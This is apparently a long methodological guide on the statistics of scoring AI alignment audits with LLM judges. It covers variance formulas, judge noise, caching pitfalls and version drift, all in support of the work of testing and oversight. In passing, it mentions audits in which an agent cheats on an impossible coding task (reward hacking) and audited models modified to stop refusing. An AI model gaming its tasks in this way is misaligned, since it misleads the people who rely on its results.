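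| Finding transcripts for people to read | 5, flagging if at least two do | Few misses and few false alarms, unless errors are strongly correlated |

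## When do more transcripts or more judges help more than more repeats?

For a mean score, more transcripts almost always help more than more repeats, because scores usually vary much more between transcripts than between repeated judgments of the same transcript. More judges help when a claim is meant to hold beyond one judge. Repeats are more useful when transcripts are expensive or two audited models behave alike, and they can matter a lot for an elicitation rate.

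### The variance of a mean score

Suppose an auditor collects $N$ independent transcripts and the judge scores each one $k$ times. The average score of a transcript is its expected score $\mu_t$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2/k$. The expected scores also vary from transcript to transcript, with variance $\sigma_t^2$. These two variances add up, and averaging over the transcripts divides their sum by $N$:

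$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma^2/k}{N}$$

More repeats shrink only the second term, while more transcripts shrink both. Take a transcript variance of 4 and a noise variance of 0.36, which is about what the two OpenAI judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* averaged:

| Transcripts | Judgments of each | Total judgments | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.209 |
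| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.202 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.200 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.093 |

With 100 transcripts, four extra judgments per transcript reduce the standard error by about 3%. Using the same 500 judgments on 500 transcripts reduces it by more than half, although the auditor then has to pay for 400 more transcripts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for models that answer each test question several times. Miller advises stopping repeats once $\sigma^2/k$ is much smaller than $\sigma_t^2$, which is already the case here with one judgment. Miller also warns against treating repeats as separate questions. An auditor who scored 100 transcripts five times each and treated the results as 500 independent scores would calculate a standard error of about 0.09 instead of the correct 0.20.

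In two benchmarks, averaging over many outputs kept mean scores fairly stable between judge runs. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, GPT-5.4 scored 10,000 stored outputs three times. A single output's scores had an average standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points across runs, but no system's mean moved by more than 0.4 points. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about compilers, GPT-5.4 Mini re-judged 100 responses from each of nine models, and every model's mean stayed within 1.15 points of its original value. Both checks rescored the same outputs, so they don't show how far the means would move with a new sample of outputs.

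### When transcripts are expensive

Let $c_t$ be the cost of producing a transcript and $c_j$ the cost of judging it once. A budget $B$ then buys $N = B/(c_t + kc_j)$ transcripts, and the variance of the mean becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma^2/k)(c_t + kc_j)}{B}$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $k$. One is $\sigma_t^2c_jk$, which grows with the number of repeats, and the other is $\sigma^2c_t/k$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of judgments per transcript is

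$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\,c_t}{\sigma_t^2\,c_j}}$$

With the variances above, $k^*$ is 0.95 if a transcript costs ten times as much as a judgment, and 3 if it costs 100 times as much. The next table gives the standard errors when the budget is just enough for 100 transcripts judged once:

| Cost of a transcript | 1 judgment each | 3 judgments each | 5 judgments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 judgments | 0.209 | 0.221 | 0.236 |
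| 100 judgments | 0.209 | 0.205 | 0.206 |

Even when transcripts are very expensive, three judgments improve on one by only 2%. Repeats help more when the judge is noisier. If the noise variance were also 4, the best number of judgments would be about three at the lower cost ratio and ten at the higher one.

Long audits can plausibly reach the upper part of this range. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri's auditor model 60 turns per audit. If the auditor model and the audited model each reread the whole conversation at every turn, together they read about 60 times as much text as a judge that reads it once. Providers often charge less for text they have already processed, so the cost ratio is probably lower.

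### New scenarios or new conversations

The formula for the mean assumes that the transcripts are independent, but audits often run each scenario more than once. Two transcripts from the same scenario tend to have similar scores, so the second adds less information than a transcript from a new scenario would.

To allow for this, split the transcript variance into a part $\sigma_s^2$ between scenarios and a part $\sigma_u^2$ between conversations that start from the same scenario. With $S$ scenarios, $m$ conversations each and $k$ judgments per conversation,

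$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{1}{S}\left(\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mk}\right)$$

Suppose the variance of 4 is made up of 3 between scenarios and 1 between conversations. Running 200 scenarios once gives a standard error of 0.148, while running 100 scenarios twice gives 0.192. For a fixed number of conversations, new scenarios are never worse than reruns under this formula.

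Anthropic's Petri 2.0 comparison ran each of 181 seed instructions with two auditor models, giving 362 transcripts per model tested. If its scores varied as in this example, the standard error of a model's mean would be 0.14, whereas treating the transcripts as independent would give 0.11. Miller recommends using clustered standard errors for such data, because they account for similarity within each group. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

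Reruns are still useful for learning about a particular scenario. In Bloom's reruns, scores varied most for scenarios with middling average scores, and Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern across five variants of each of ten scenarios. If the list of scenarios is fixed, extra runs should go mostly to those with middling averages.

The Bloom researchers also repeated whole suites, generating three suites of 100 transcripts for each of 16 models and four behaviours. They published the standard deviation of the elicitation rate across the three suites. Each suite had new scenarios, conversations and judgments, so the standard deviation includes variation from all three. It was mostly small, but a standard deviation from only three suites is very imprecise. By chance, it can easily be anywhere from a sixth of the true value to almost twice it, so a short error bar on one model is weak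 evidence that its rate is stable.

### Two models on the same scenarios

Most audits compare models, and running both on the same scenarios removes some of the variation. If one scenario is unusually provocative, it tends to raise both scores, and the effect partly cancels in the difference. With correlation $r$ between the two models' expected scores and the same variances for both, the variance of the mean difference is

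$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X_A - \bar X_B) = \frac{2\sigma_t^2(1-r) + 2\sigma^2/k}{N}$$

The correlation reduces the first term and leaves the judge's noise alone, so noise makes up more of what remains:

| Correlation between the models | 1 judgment each | 5 judgments each | Reduction from repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (or different scenarios) | 0.295 | 0.285 | 3% |
| 0.50 | 0.217 | 0.204 | 6% |
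| 0.75 | 0.165 | 0.146 | 11% |

These are standard errors for 100 scenarios. Using the same scenarios helps much more than repeating the judgments, and it costs nothing extra. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. The correlation may well be lower in Petri audits, because the auditor model improvises, so two audits from the same seed instruction can go in different directions. In the example above, where a quarter of the transcript variance comes from the conversation, the correlation can't exceed 0.75.

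Miller also gives a formula for the number of scenarios needed to detect a difference of $\delta$. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-positive rate, it is

$$N = \frac{7.85\,\left[2\sigma_t^2(1-r) + 2\sigma^2/k\right]}{\delta^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes about 930 scenarios with one judgment per transcript, or about 810 with five. Detecting a difference of 0.5 points takes about 150 scenarios with one judgment, or about 130 with five. An audit of a few hundred scenarios may therefore miss a slight regression, and re-judging the same transcripts will rarely change that.

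*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is an example of a Petri audit large enough for small differences. It ran 100 seed instructions for each of 15 kinds of failure on the original GPT-4.1 and on several fine-tuned versions. The mean scores for concerning behaviour were 2.82 for the original model and 2.91 to 3.04 for the others. If the scores varied as in the example with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of each difference would be 0.056 with one judgment and 0.053 with five. The largest difference, 0.22, would be clear either way, and the smallest, 0.09, would be doubtful either way. (Audits of the same kind of failure may also resemble one another, which would make the true errors larger.)

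*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when models were compared on the same questions, randomness in their answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question made the comparison much more precise. Each of Wang's repeats is a new answer from the model, so it corresponds to running a scenario again. These repeats are most useful when the set of questions is fixed. An auditor who can easily generate new scenarios would do at least as well by adding scenarios. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance between the two kinds of noise could differ in an audit.

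### Elicitation rates

Repeats reduce the noise in a mean score without changing its expected value. But they can change what the audit measures when it reports an elicitation rate. Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts each have a 25% chance of reaching the threshold of 7 on any one run, and the other 80 have no chance. A single run flags an average of five transcripts, a rate of 5%.

Suppose also that the judge gives those 20 transcripts a 5, 6 or 7 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Their long-run mean is 6, and applying the threshold to that mean gives a rate of 0%. Other ways of combining five judgments give other answers:

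| How the audit counts a transcript | Average elicitation rate |
|---|---|
| One judgment reaches 7 | 5% |
| The share of five judgments that reach 7 | 5% |
| At least one of five reaches 7 | 15% |
| A majority of five reaches 7 | 2% |
| The average of five scores reaches 7 | 0.02% |
| The long-run mean reaches 7 | 0% |

Averaging doesn't always lower the rate. If the judge gave the same 20 transcripts a 10 in a quarter of runs and a 6 in the rest, a single run would still flag 5% of the audit on average. But each of those transcripts would have a long-run mean of 7, so the rate based on the mean would be 20%.

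Each figure measures something different, and none of them establishes how many transcripts really contain misconduct. The share of judgments that reach the threshold seems best for comparing audits. Its expected value is the same for any number of repeats, so an audit with one judgment per transcript can be compared with one that used five.

If the judge flags transcript $t$ in a share $p_t$ of runs, the variance of this rate is

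$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_t) + \operatorname{E}[p_t(1-p_t)]/k}{N}$$

In the example, the variance between transcripts is 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.0375. With 100 transcripts, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with one judgment each and 1.3 with five. Because the noise variance is nearly four times the transcript variance, the optimal number of judgments per transcript, $k^*$, is about six even if a transcript costs only ten times as much as a judgment.

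Now suppose that the judge flags the same 5% of transcripts on every run and never flags the others. With one judgment per transcript, the standard error is again 2.2 points, but repeats don't reduce it. An auditor can't distinguish the two cases from a single run, because the total variance of a yes-or-no verdict depends only on the average rate. To know whether repeats are worthwhile, the auditor has to re-judge at least a sample of the transcripts. Collecting 500 transcripts would reduce the standard error to 1.0 point in both cases.

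Lowering the temperature is no substitute for repeats. Miller considers yes-or-no questions for which the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the noise adds 1/6. At temperature zero, every chance rounds to 0 or 1, so the noise disappears but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total variance of a single run is therefore 1/4 at either temperature. Repeats can bring it down toward 1/12 at temperature 1, but they can't reduce it at temperature zero.

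In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) observed a related shift in real judges. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the variation between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the variation between different wordings of the prompt rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Repeating one prompt can't average out the variation between wordings.

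### Variance components and decision studies

So far the judge has been fixed. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in full in 1972, treats the judge as one more source of variation. First, every judge scores every transcript several times, and the researcher estimates a variance component for each source. Then, in a decision study, the researcher uses those components to predict the precision of untried designs.

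For transcripts, judges and repeats, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{tj}^2}{NJ} + \frac{\sigma^2}{NJk}$$

$J$ is the number of judges. $\sigma_j^2$ reflects how much judges differ in general leniency, and $\sigma_{tj}^2$ reflects how much they disagree about particular transcripts. Each component's contribution shrinks only as the quantities in its denominator grow, so adding transcripts or repeats does not reduce the variance from leniency.

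To continue the example, suppose that 3.5 of the transcript variance of 4 is common to all judges and 0.5 is specific to each judge. Judges also differ in leniency by about half a point, so $\sigma_j^2 = 0.25$:

| Transcripts | Judges | Repeats | Standard error for these judges | Standard error for judges in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.209 | 0.542 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.202 | 0.539 |
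| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.093 | 0.509 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 0.195 | 0.348 |
| 500 | 3 | 1 | 0.087 | 0.302 |

Which column applies depends on the claim. If a developer always uses the same judge and wants to know whether a new model's score differs from the last one's, the judge's leniency doesn't count as error. Saying that a model scores 3.2 for deception, without mentioning the judge, implies that another competent judge would have given a similar score. The larger errors apply to that claim, and more transcripts hardly reduce them.

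If several judges are about equally good, noisy and expensive, one judgment from each of five judges is better than five from one judge. Both options reduce the noise equally, but using five judges also reduces the two judge components. An auditor who can afford several judgments per transcript should probably spread them over several judges, after running enough repeats to know how noisy each judge is.

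*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a decision study with simulated ratings. Repeated runs of one judge and prompt had an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once the choice of judge and prompt counted as error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, and one run from each of three judges raised it to 0.87. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the method but are not evidence about real judges. The simulation also shows how imprecise a variance estimate can be with few judges. With three judges, the estimated variance in leniency was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

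These formulas treat the points of a scale as equally spaced. As an alternative, UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes Bayesian regression models that can handle pass/fail verdicts and ordered scores directly. These regressions estimate the differences between judges and between audited models at the same time, with a range of plausible values for each.

### Judge choice in a safety benchmark

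*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a decision study on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the prompt and up to eight repeats.

The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between responses within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, and judges' differing reactions to the prompt wording contributed 12.4%. Repeat noise was large for individual responses, but averaging over so many judgments reduced it to less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean.

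Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts and eight repeats would reduce it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. At the original budget, using more judges and fewer responses would reduce the standard error by just 9%, so the 49% reduction requires spending more.

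The 43.8% is a rough figure because it comes from only three judges. Leaving out any one judge changed the combined share of the judge-related components from 73% to between 68% and 83%, so the large share wasn't due to a single outlier. The choice of judge seems to have mattered less in *VEILED-SH* (2026), a benchmark on indirect expressions of self-harm. Three judges read the same responses to 2,001 prompts, and the share they judged fully in line with the reference policy differed by 0.5 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the system and the policy. Leaving out any one judge changed the panel's average rate by at most 2.13 points and kept the systems in broadly the same order.

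Ignoring the judge component makes a larger audit look more certain than it should. Messing simulated chatbot comparisons, computed each confidence interval from one judge and one prompt, and checked how often the interval contained the average over all three judges and five prompts. Nominal 95% intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons but contained the average only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the additional data narrowed the interval around that one judge's answer.

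### The ceiling with one judge

A judge's general leniency cancels when the same judge scores two models, but disagreement between judges about particular models remains, for instance when one judge favours its own model family. Anand measured this disagreement with about 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers on a scale from 0 to 5. The study used up to nine judges, three repeats and, for the public benchmarks, 42 systems, each a combination of a model and a prompt configuration.

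Anand asks how reliably the average scores separate the systems. Let $\sigma_m^2$ be the variance between systems and $\sigma_{mj}^2$ the variance from judges' disagreements about particular systems. With one judge, increasing the number of items eventually removes every other source of error, and the reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mj}^2}$$

No number of items can raise it above this ceiling. The height of the ceiling depends on which judges the study admits:

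| Items | Ceiling with all nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Items selected to separate systems | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The three judges missing from the last column were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one of the six, served by another provider. The ceiling also depends on the scoring instructions. Anand's MT-Bench figures come from a generic scale. When the judges used the benchmark's own instructions and reference answers, the ceiling for the same systems, items and judges rose from 0.62 to 0.80. With 30 items, three judges were then enough for a reliability of 0.80, compared with 18 judges before. Better instructions may therefore improve reliability for less money than a larger panel.

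Under those instructions, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77, at a reliability of 0.75. With one judge, adding items could raise reliability only to just below 0.80. For every budget Anand examined, the best design used a single run. On MT-Bench, the best design was 30 items and four judges for 120 judgments, and 108 items and ten judges for 1,080. These calculations include only the cost of judging. If transcripts were expensive, the best design would use even more judges per item.

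When judges compared answers directly, the ceiling rose to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1), almost the maximum of 1. However, this test had only 11 usable systems, and direct comparisons bring back the order effects described earlier.

The same limit applies to the difference between two models' mean scores. The judge component adds $2\sigma_{mj}^2/J$ to the variance of the difference, however many transcripts there are. If judges typically differ by 0.15 points on a particular model ($\sigma_{mj} = 0.15$), the standard error can't fall below 0.21 with one judge or 0.12 with three. An auditor with one judge could then never establish that a 0.2-point difference would hold across competent judges in general.

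More judges don't guarantee a more accurate result. On a set of news summaries with expert ratings, Anand went from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Yang and colleagues found that juries drawn from different model families were less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. An error that all the judges share doesn't appear in any of the variance components.

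### From benchmarks to audits

The formulas apply to audits, but the components may differ in size. Messing's judges gave safe-or-unsafe verdicts on single responses, 94% of which were safe, and Anand's rated the general quality of chatbot answers. Neither study included an auditor model that improvises a long conversation. Anand's systems also ranged from 2024 models to current ones, while an audit often compares a model with its immediate predecessor. When Anand kept only ten frontier models, the systems' share of the variance on MT-Bench fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. A smaller $\sigma_m^2$ lowers the ceiling unless the judges' disagreements shrink too.

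In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) analysed real multi-turn audits, running eight Norwegian safety scenarios ten times for each combination of audited model, auditor model and judge. Some of the audited models had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. The audited model explained 52% of the variance left after allowing for the other two factors, the auditor model 28% and the judge 25%. Each percentage has its own baseline, so they don't add up to 100. The researchers argue that much of the judge's effect is leniency and cancels when comparing models, although they didn't measure how much. The auditor model's effect doesn't cancel in the same way, because the choice of auditor changes how large the difference between two audited models appears.

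They also conclude that ten runs are enough for a score to settle within about one point out of 100. For ordinary models, the average distance from the ten-run score fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. But the nine-run score shares nine of its runs with the ten-run score, and that overlap alone would produce a ninefold drop. If the runs are independent and roughly normal, a distance of 8.3 implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for the ten-run score and about 5 for the difference between two models. Ten runs are therefore enough to detect a difference of 20 points between models, but not one of 5.

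Bloom's results also depend on the model that conducts the conversation. In one test, an ordinary model and a version instructed to become ever more enthusiastic differed by one point when GPT-5 had that role, but by about six when other models did. Changing how much the evaluating model reasoned also changed the ranking of four Claude models on self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour themselves when judging. The rankings agreed only weakly across settings (Kendall's W = 0.38), though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased nearly every time.

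Slater and colleagues found even larger effects of the set-up in Petri. They ran 20 audits per condition and averaged the scores of three judges, whose agreement (alpha) was 0.63 to 0.75. For reward hacking, where an agent cheats on an impossible coding task, giving the auditor model a real codebase to draw on lowered one mean score from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving it records of the audited model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised another from 1.7 to 6.1, and much of that increase remained when it received only the benchmark's abstract. With a transcript variance of 4, the standard error of a mean over 20 audits would be about 0.45, so these shifts are far too large to be judge noise. The effects were much less consistent for sycophancy and harmful compliance. Evaluators with money left after judging each transcript once would probably learn more by varying the auditor model or its instructions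 than by repeating the judgments.

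## How should repeat scoring be run and reported, and how long does the result hold?

To measure a judge's noise, an auditor has it score a sample of stored transcripts several more times under fixed conditions. The result applies only to that version of the judge, with the same prompt and settings, on similar transcripts. Within a version, the noise seems to stay about the same from day to day. A new version can shift the average score by more than the typical noise in a single score.

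### Choosing the transcripts

The sample needs transcripts from the whole range of scores. If it contains only innocent conversations, the judge will probably look very consistent, and the auditor will learn nothing about its behaviour near the threshold. A random sample has nearly the same problem when misconduct is rare. It's better to group the transcripts by their first score, take extra ones from the group near the threshold, and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

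Suppose an audit has 400 transcripts and a threshold of 7:

| First score | Transcripts in the audit | Transcripts re-judged | Average noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 320 | 30 | 0.1 |
| 5 to 8 | 60 | 40 | 1.2 |
| 9 or 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.4 |

The plain average over the 80 re-judged transcripts is 0.69, which gives a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 0.83 points. But half of the sample comes from the noisiest group, which makes up only 15% of the audit. The auditor should weight each group by its share of the audit instead. With $N_h$ transcripts in group $h$ and an average noise variance of $s_h^2$, this gives

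$$\hat\sigma^2 = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,s_h^2 = 0.80(0.1) + 0.15(1.2) + 0.05(0.4) = 0.28$$

The SEM is then 0.53 points. The middle group's SEM of 1.1 points is also worth publishing because it matters more for the elicitation rate.

All the repeats should be new judgments. The first score determined each transcript's group, so including it would bring back the selection bias that comes from re-judging flagged transcripts. Five judgments of 80 transcripts come to 400, which doubles the cost of judging in this example. The cost of producing the transcripts, which is probably larger, stays the same.

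### Fixing the conditions

Before the first repeat, the auditor fixes the judge's exact version, the prompt and scoring instructions, the temperature, the reasoning effort, the limit on output length and the software that extracts the score. Meridian Labs warns that changing the scoring instructions partway through invalidates a comparison. An auditor who improves the instructions has to use the new ones to re-run every side of the comparison.

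Providers don't always apply the settings a user chooses. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) checked how providers handled their requests and found four contradictions with the documentation. One provider silently ignored a limit on output length, and the model exceeded it 39-fold. Another rejected a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6. A few test requests are enough to catch problems like these.

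Each repeat should be a separate request that contains the transcript and the instructions but no earlier score. If the request includes the judge's earlier score of 7, the judge will probably give a 7 again. Spreading the repeats over several hours or days also makes them more independent. Zhu and Zhang left at least two hours between rounds in their follow-up tests.

The auditor also needs a log of every call. Anand recorded the model version, the time, a hash of the prompt (a short code that changes if the prompt changes) and the provider's identifier for the response. Zhu and Zhang also kept the raw response, the number of retries and the reason the judge stopped writing, which shows whether it finished or reached its length limit. With the raw responses, an auditor who finds a mistake in the extraction software can fix it without paying for new judgments.

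Logging the version can be difficult. Many model names are aliases and may refer to a different version after an update, according to UK AISI's *Caching*, part of the documentation for Inspect, the evaluation framework that runs Petri. The auditor should request a dated version where one exists. The name in the response may not identify the version. The service that Anand used, for example, repeated the alias.

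### Stored answers that look like agreement

Anand sent requests through a gateway, a service that forwards them to model providers. At first, 99.8% of the repeats came back as exact copies of an earlier response because the gateway had saved each answer and returned it when the same request arrived again. The judge never read those items a second time, so its noise variance came out as zero. Anand detected this from the response identifiers, which show whether an answer is new or a copy even when the text is the same.

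Without identifiers, an auditor can compare the explanations from repeated runs. Long explanations that match word for word are almost certainly cached if the temperature was 1, but they could come from new runs if it was 0.

Inspect can store answers too. By default, it keeps an answer for a week and reuses it when the model, prompt, settings, tools and epoch number all match. Separate epochs normally get separate answers, but a user can turn off this separation. An auditor who rescores the same log twice with storage on could also get all the old answers back, because the requests are identical. Petri leaves storage off by default.

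With prompt caching, the provider saves the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. This helps when the prompt contains a long transcript, because processing the prompt then accounts for most of the computation. The model still generates a new answer each time, so its scores can vary.

Prompt caching can make repeats much cheaper. According to UK AISI, Anthropic charges roughly 25% more than the normal input price to save a prompt and 90% less to reuse it. Reading one transcript five times then costs $1.25 + 4 \times 0.1 = 1.65$ times the normal price of a single reading, instead of 5 times that price. The judge's output still costs full price. The saving isn't guaranteed, since prompt caching did not work in Anand's set-up.

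Gupta and colleagues gave up this saving by adding unique text to every prompt. This made their repeats more independent, because judgments that reuse a processed prompt share any rounding errors from processing it, but the prompts were no longer identical. If the judge samples at a temperature well above zero, shared rounding errors probably matter very little, so it seems better to turn off stored answers, leave prompt caching on and keep the prompts identical.

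### Scores that go missing

Judges can also look more consistent than they are when failed judgments drop out of the data. Anand initially set the output limit just high enough for a score, so some reasoning models returned empty answers. One judge was then missing from the panel, though the reported design still included it. Zhu and Zhang lost a whole round of 100 judgments in a similar way, because the setting meant to turn off reasoning never reached the provider and every response hit the length limit.

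Failures often depend on what the judge was about to write, so they can bias the average score as well as reduce the amount of data. Suppose a judge gives a transcript an 8 in half of its runs and a 4 in the other half. Explanations for an 8 are longer, and 40% of them hit the length limit before the judge gives the score. The expected score is 6, but the usable scores average 5.5. Retrying the failed calls doesn't remove this bias, because the retries fail in the same way. The original Petri judge allows three retries by default, according to Safety Research's *Scorers*. An auditor who uses retries should publish how many calls needed one.

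Software that records a default score, such as 1, when it can't find a real one causes a worse problem. If the judge fails on the same ten long transcripts in every run, the log shows perfect agreement on a harmless score for all ten. But if the judge would always give a transcript an 8 and fails at random in a fifth of its runs, its recorded scores might be 8, 8, 1, 8 and 8, and the defaults create a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 7^2 = 7.84$. These defaults can therefore make a judge look too consistent or much too noisy. They would be especially hard to spot in Petri's scores. Meridian Labs explains that Petri's judge justifies only scores above 1, so a default of 1 would look just like a real 1.

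When a judge's reply is malformed, the software should record "no score", and the audit should publish the number of failures. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered comparison of judges, reports the share of comparisons on which each judge returned three identical verdicts and the number on which it returned three valid ones (493 to 500 per judge). The treatment of failures can change the result noticeably. In one of Zhu and Zhang's tests, repeated rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the researchers excluded malformed replies and 92.8% when they counted those replies as disagreements.

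Scores outside the permitted scale also need a rule. Sunkavalli's judges sometimes gave a 100 when the instructions allowed only multiples of 40. Sunkavalli changed such scores to the nearest permitted value, following a rule set in advance, and kept the originals.

### The same request on another day

Zhu and Zhang set out to test whether a model can tell from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. They first had to show that the model's readings were stable, and they set the pass marks in advance. The readings failed two stability tests, so the researchers published a study of the instability instead.

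In one test, the model saw part of each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem and gave each a probability of being correct. The researchers ranked the solutions by probability, then repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session, with the model at temperature zero throughout. The median rank correlation between the original and repeated rankings was 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.90.

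Yet the probabilities themselves hardly moved, with a median change of 0.007. The rankings failed because the solutions differed too little to rank reliably. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong. In a typical group, the closest two probabilities differed by only $3 \times 10^{-10}$, so the slightest change could swap them. Averaging more readings would not have helped much. The researchers simulated designs with up to 748,000 calls, and none passed in any of 500 attempts. The figure of 0.40 therefore reflects the difficulty of ranking near-ties and is weak evidence of how stable a judge's scores would be on varied audit transcripts.

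The other test used a judge that ranked ten solutions in a single answer. At least 24 hours after the original run, the researchers resent the same 100 requests unchanged. The judge returned the same full ranking 78 times, short of the pass mark of 99. Requiring the full ranking to match is very strict, because swapping any two adjacent solutions counts as a failure. The judge's top choice stayed the same 95 times, and 98.6% of all pairs stayed in the same order.

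The researchers first called this "overnight drift", but their follow-up tests ruled that out. They sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. A second round, with five test days spread over about two weeks, gave 81.5% for the same day and 81.0% for different days, so waiting longer did not measurably increase the inconsistency. Same-day agreement ranged from 78.0% to 82.5% depending on the day, which is a reason to collect repeats on more than one day.

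Same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across four providers, so changing providers did not solve the problem. Some providers return a "fingerprint" meant to identify the server's configuration, but it did not predict stability. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet its rankings matched only 88% of the time. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day of tests, and rankings with the same fingerprint matched no more often than rankings with different ones. A judge on a private server with batch-invariant software reached 98.7% agreement while the server was quiet, but only 89% when the server was handling eight other streams of requests. Auditors should therefore test such a server under a realistic load.

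An auditor who needs a full ranking can average several rankings. In a simulation based on these data, two rankings that each combined five calls matched exactly 98% of the time. It also helps to run a small pilot before setting a pass mark. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither pass mark was achievable.

Ranking ten arithmetic solutions is a harsher test than scoring one transcript, so the percentages don't carry over to audits. The comparison between days is more useful because it suggests that a noise estimate can stay valid for at least a couple of weeks, as long as the judge's version doesn't change.

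### When the judge's version changes

The best evidence on version changes comes from Sunkavalli's essay-scoring audit. It made 110,571 calls to the twelve judges, cost about $460, and covered 1,400 English essays as well as the Brazilian ones. In the main tests, the judges ran at temperature 0.7.

Repeat noise was a fairly small problem. On the Brazilian essays, nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability (Sunkavalli's term is "dependability") of 0.80 with one reading, and the other three reached it with two. The noise in a single reading had a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000, compared with about 120 points for the differences between essays. Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge, and one judge gave identical scores on every repeat at temperature zero. Average scores at the two temperatures differed by at most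 9 points.

Changing the version had a much larger effect on average scores:

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were too large to plausibly be due to chance, and nobody could have predicted their direction from the model family. Sonnet scored more leniently after one update and much more harshly after the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its average fall by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before. On a scale from 1 to 10, the same relative shift would be 1.2 points, which an auditor could easily mistake for a change in the audited model.

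These comparisons are limited because the judges all ran on one hosting platform, so the servers could partly explain the changes, and because the two Llama models belong to different generations. The changes may also be much larger or smaller for misconduct scores. Still, an auditor who changes the judge between two audits has no good reason to assume the scores remain comparable.

The old judge may also be unavailable for a check. Between the Brazilian and English parts of the study, the provider moved Claude Sonnet 4 to legacy status, and all 12 of Sunkavalli's next test requests to the model were refused. Auditors should therefore score their comparison material with both versions while both are available.

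### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a fixed set of transcripts that the auditor has the judge re-score on a schedule. A lasting change in their average score must therefore come from the judge or the software around it.

Sunkavalli used the existing essay scores to simulate such a check. Both versions of a judge scored the same 20 essays three times each, and a paired t-test was used to check whether the average change differed from zero. For four of the five version changes, the test detected the change at least 86% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions required about 100 essays.

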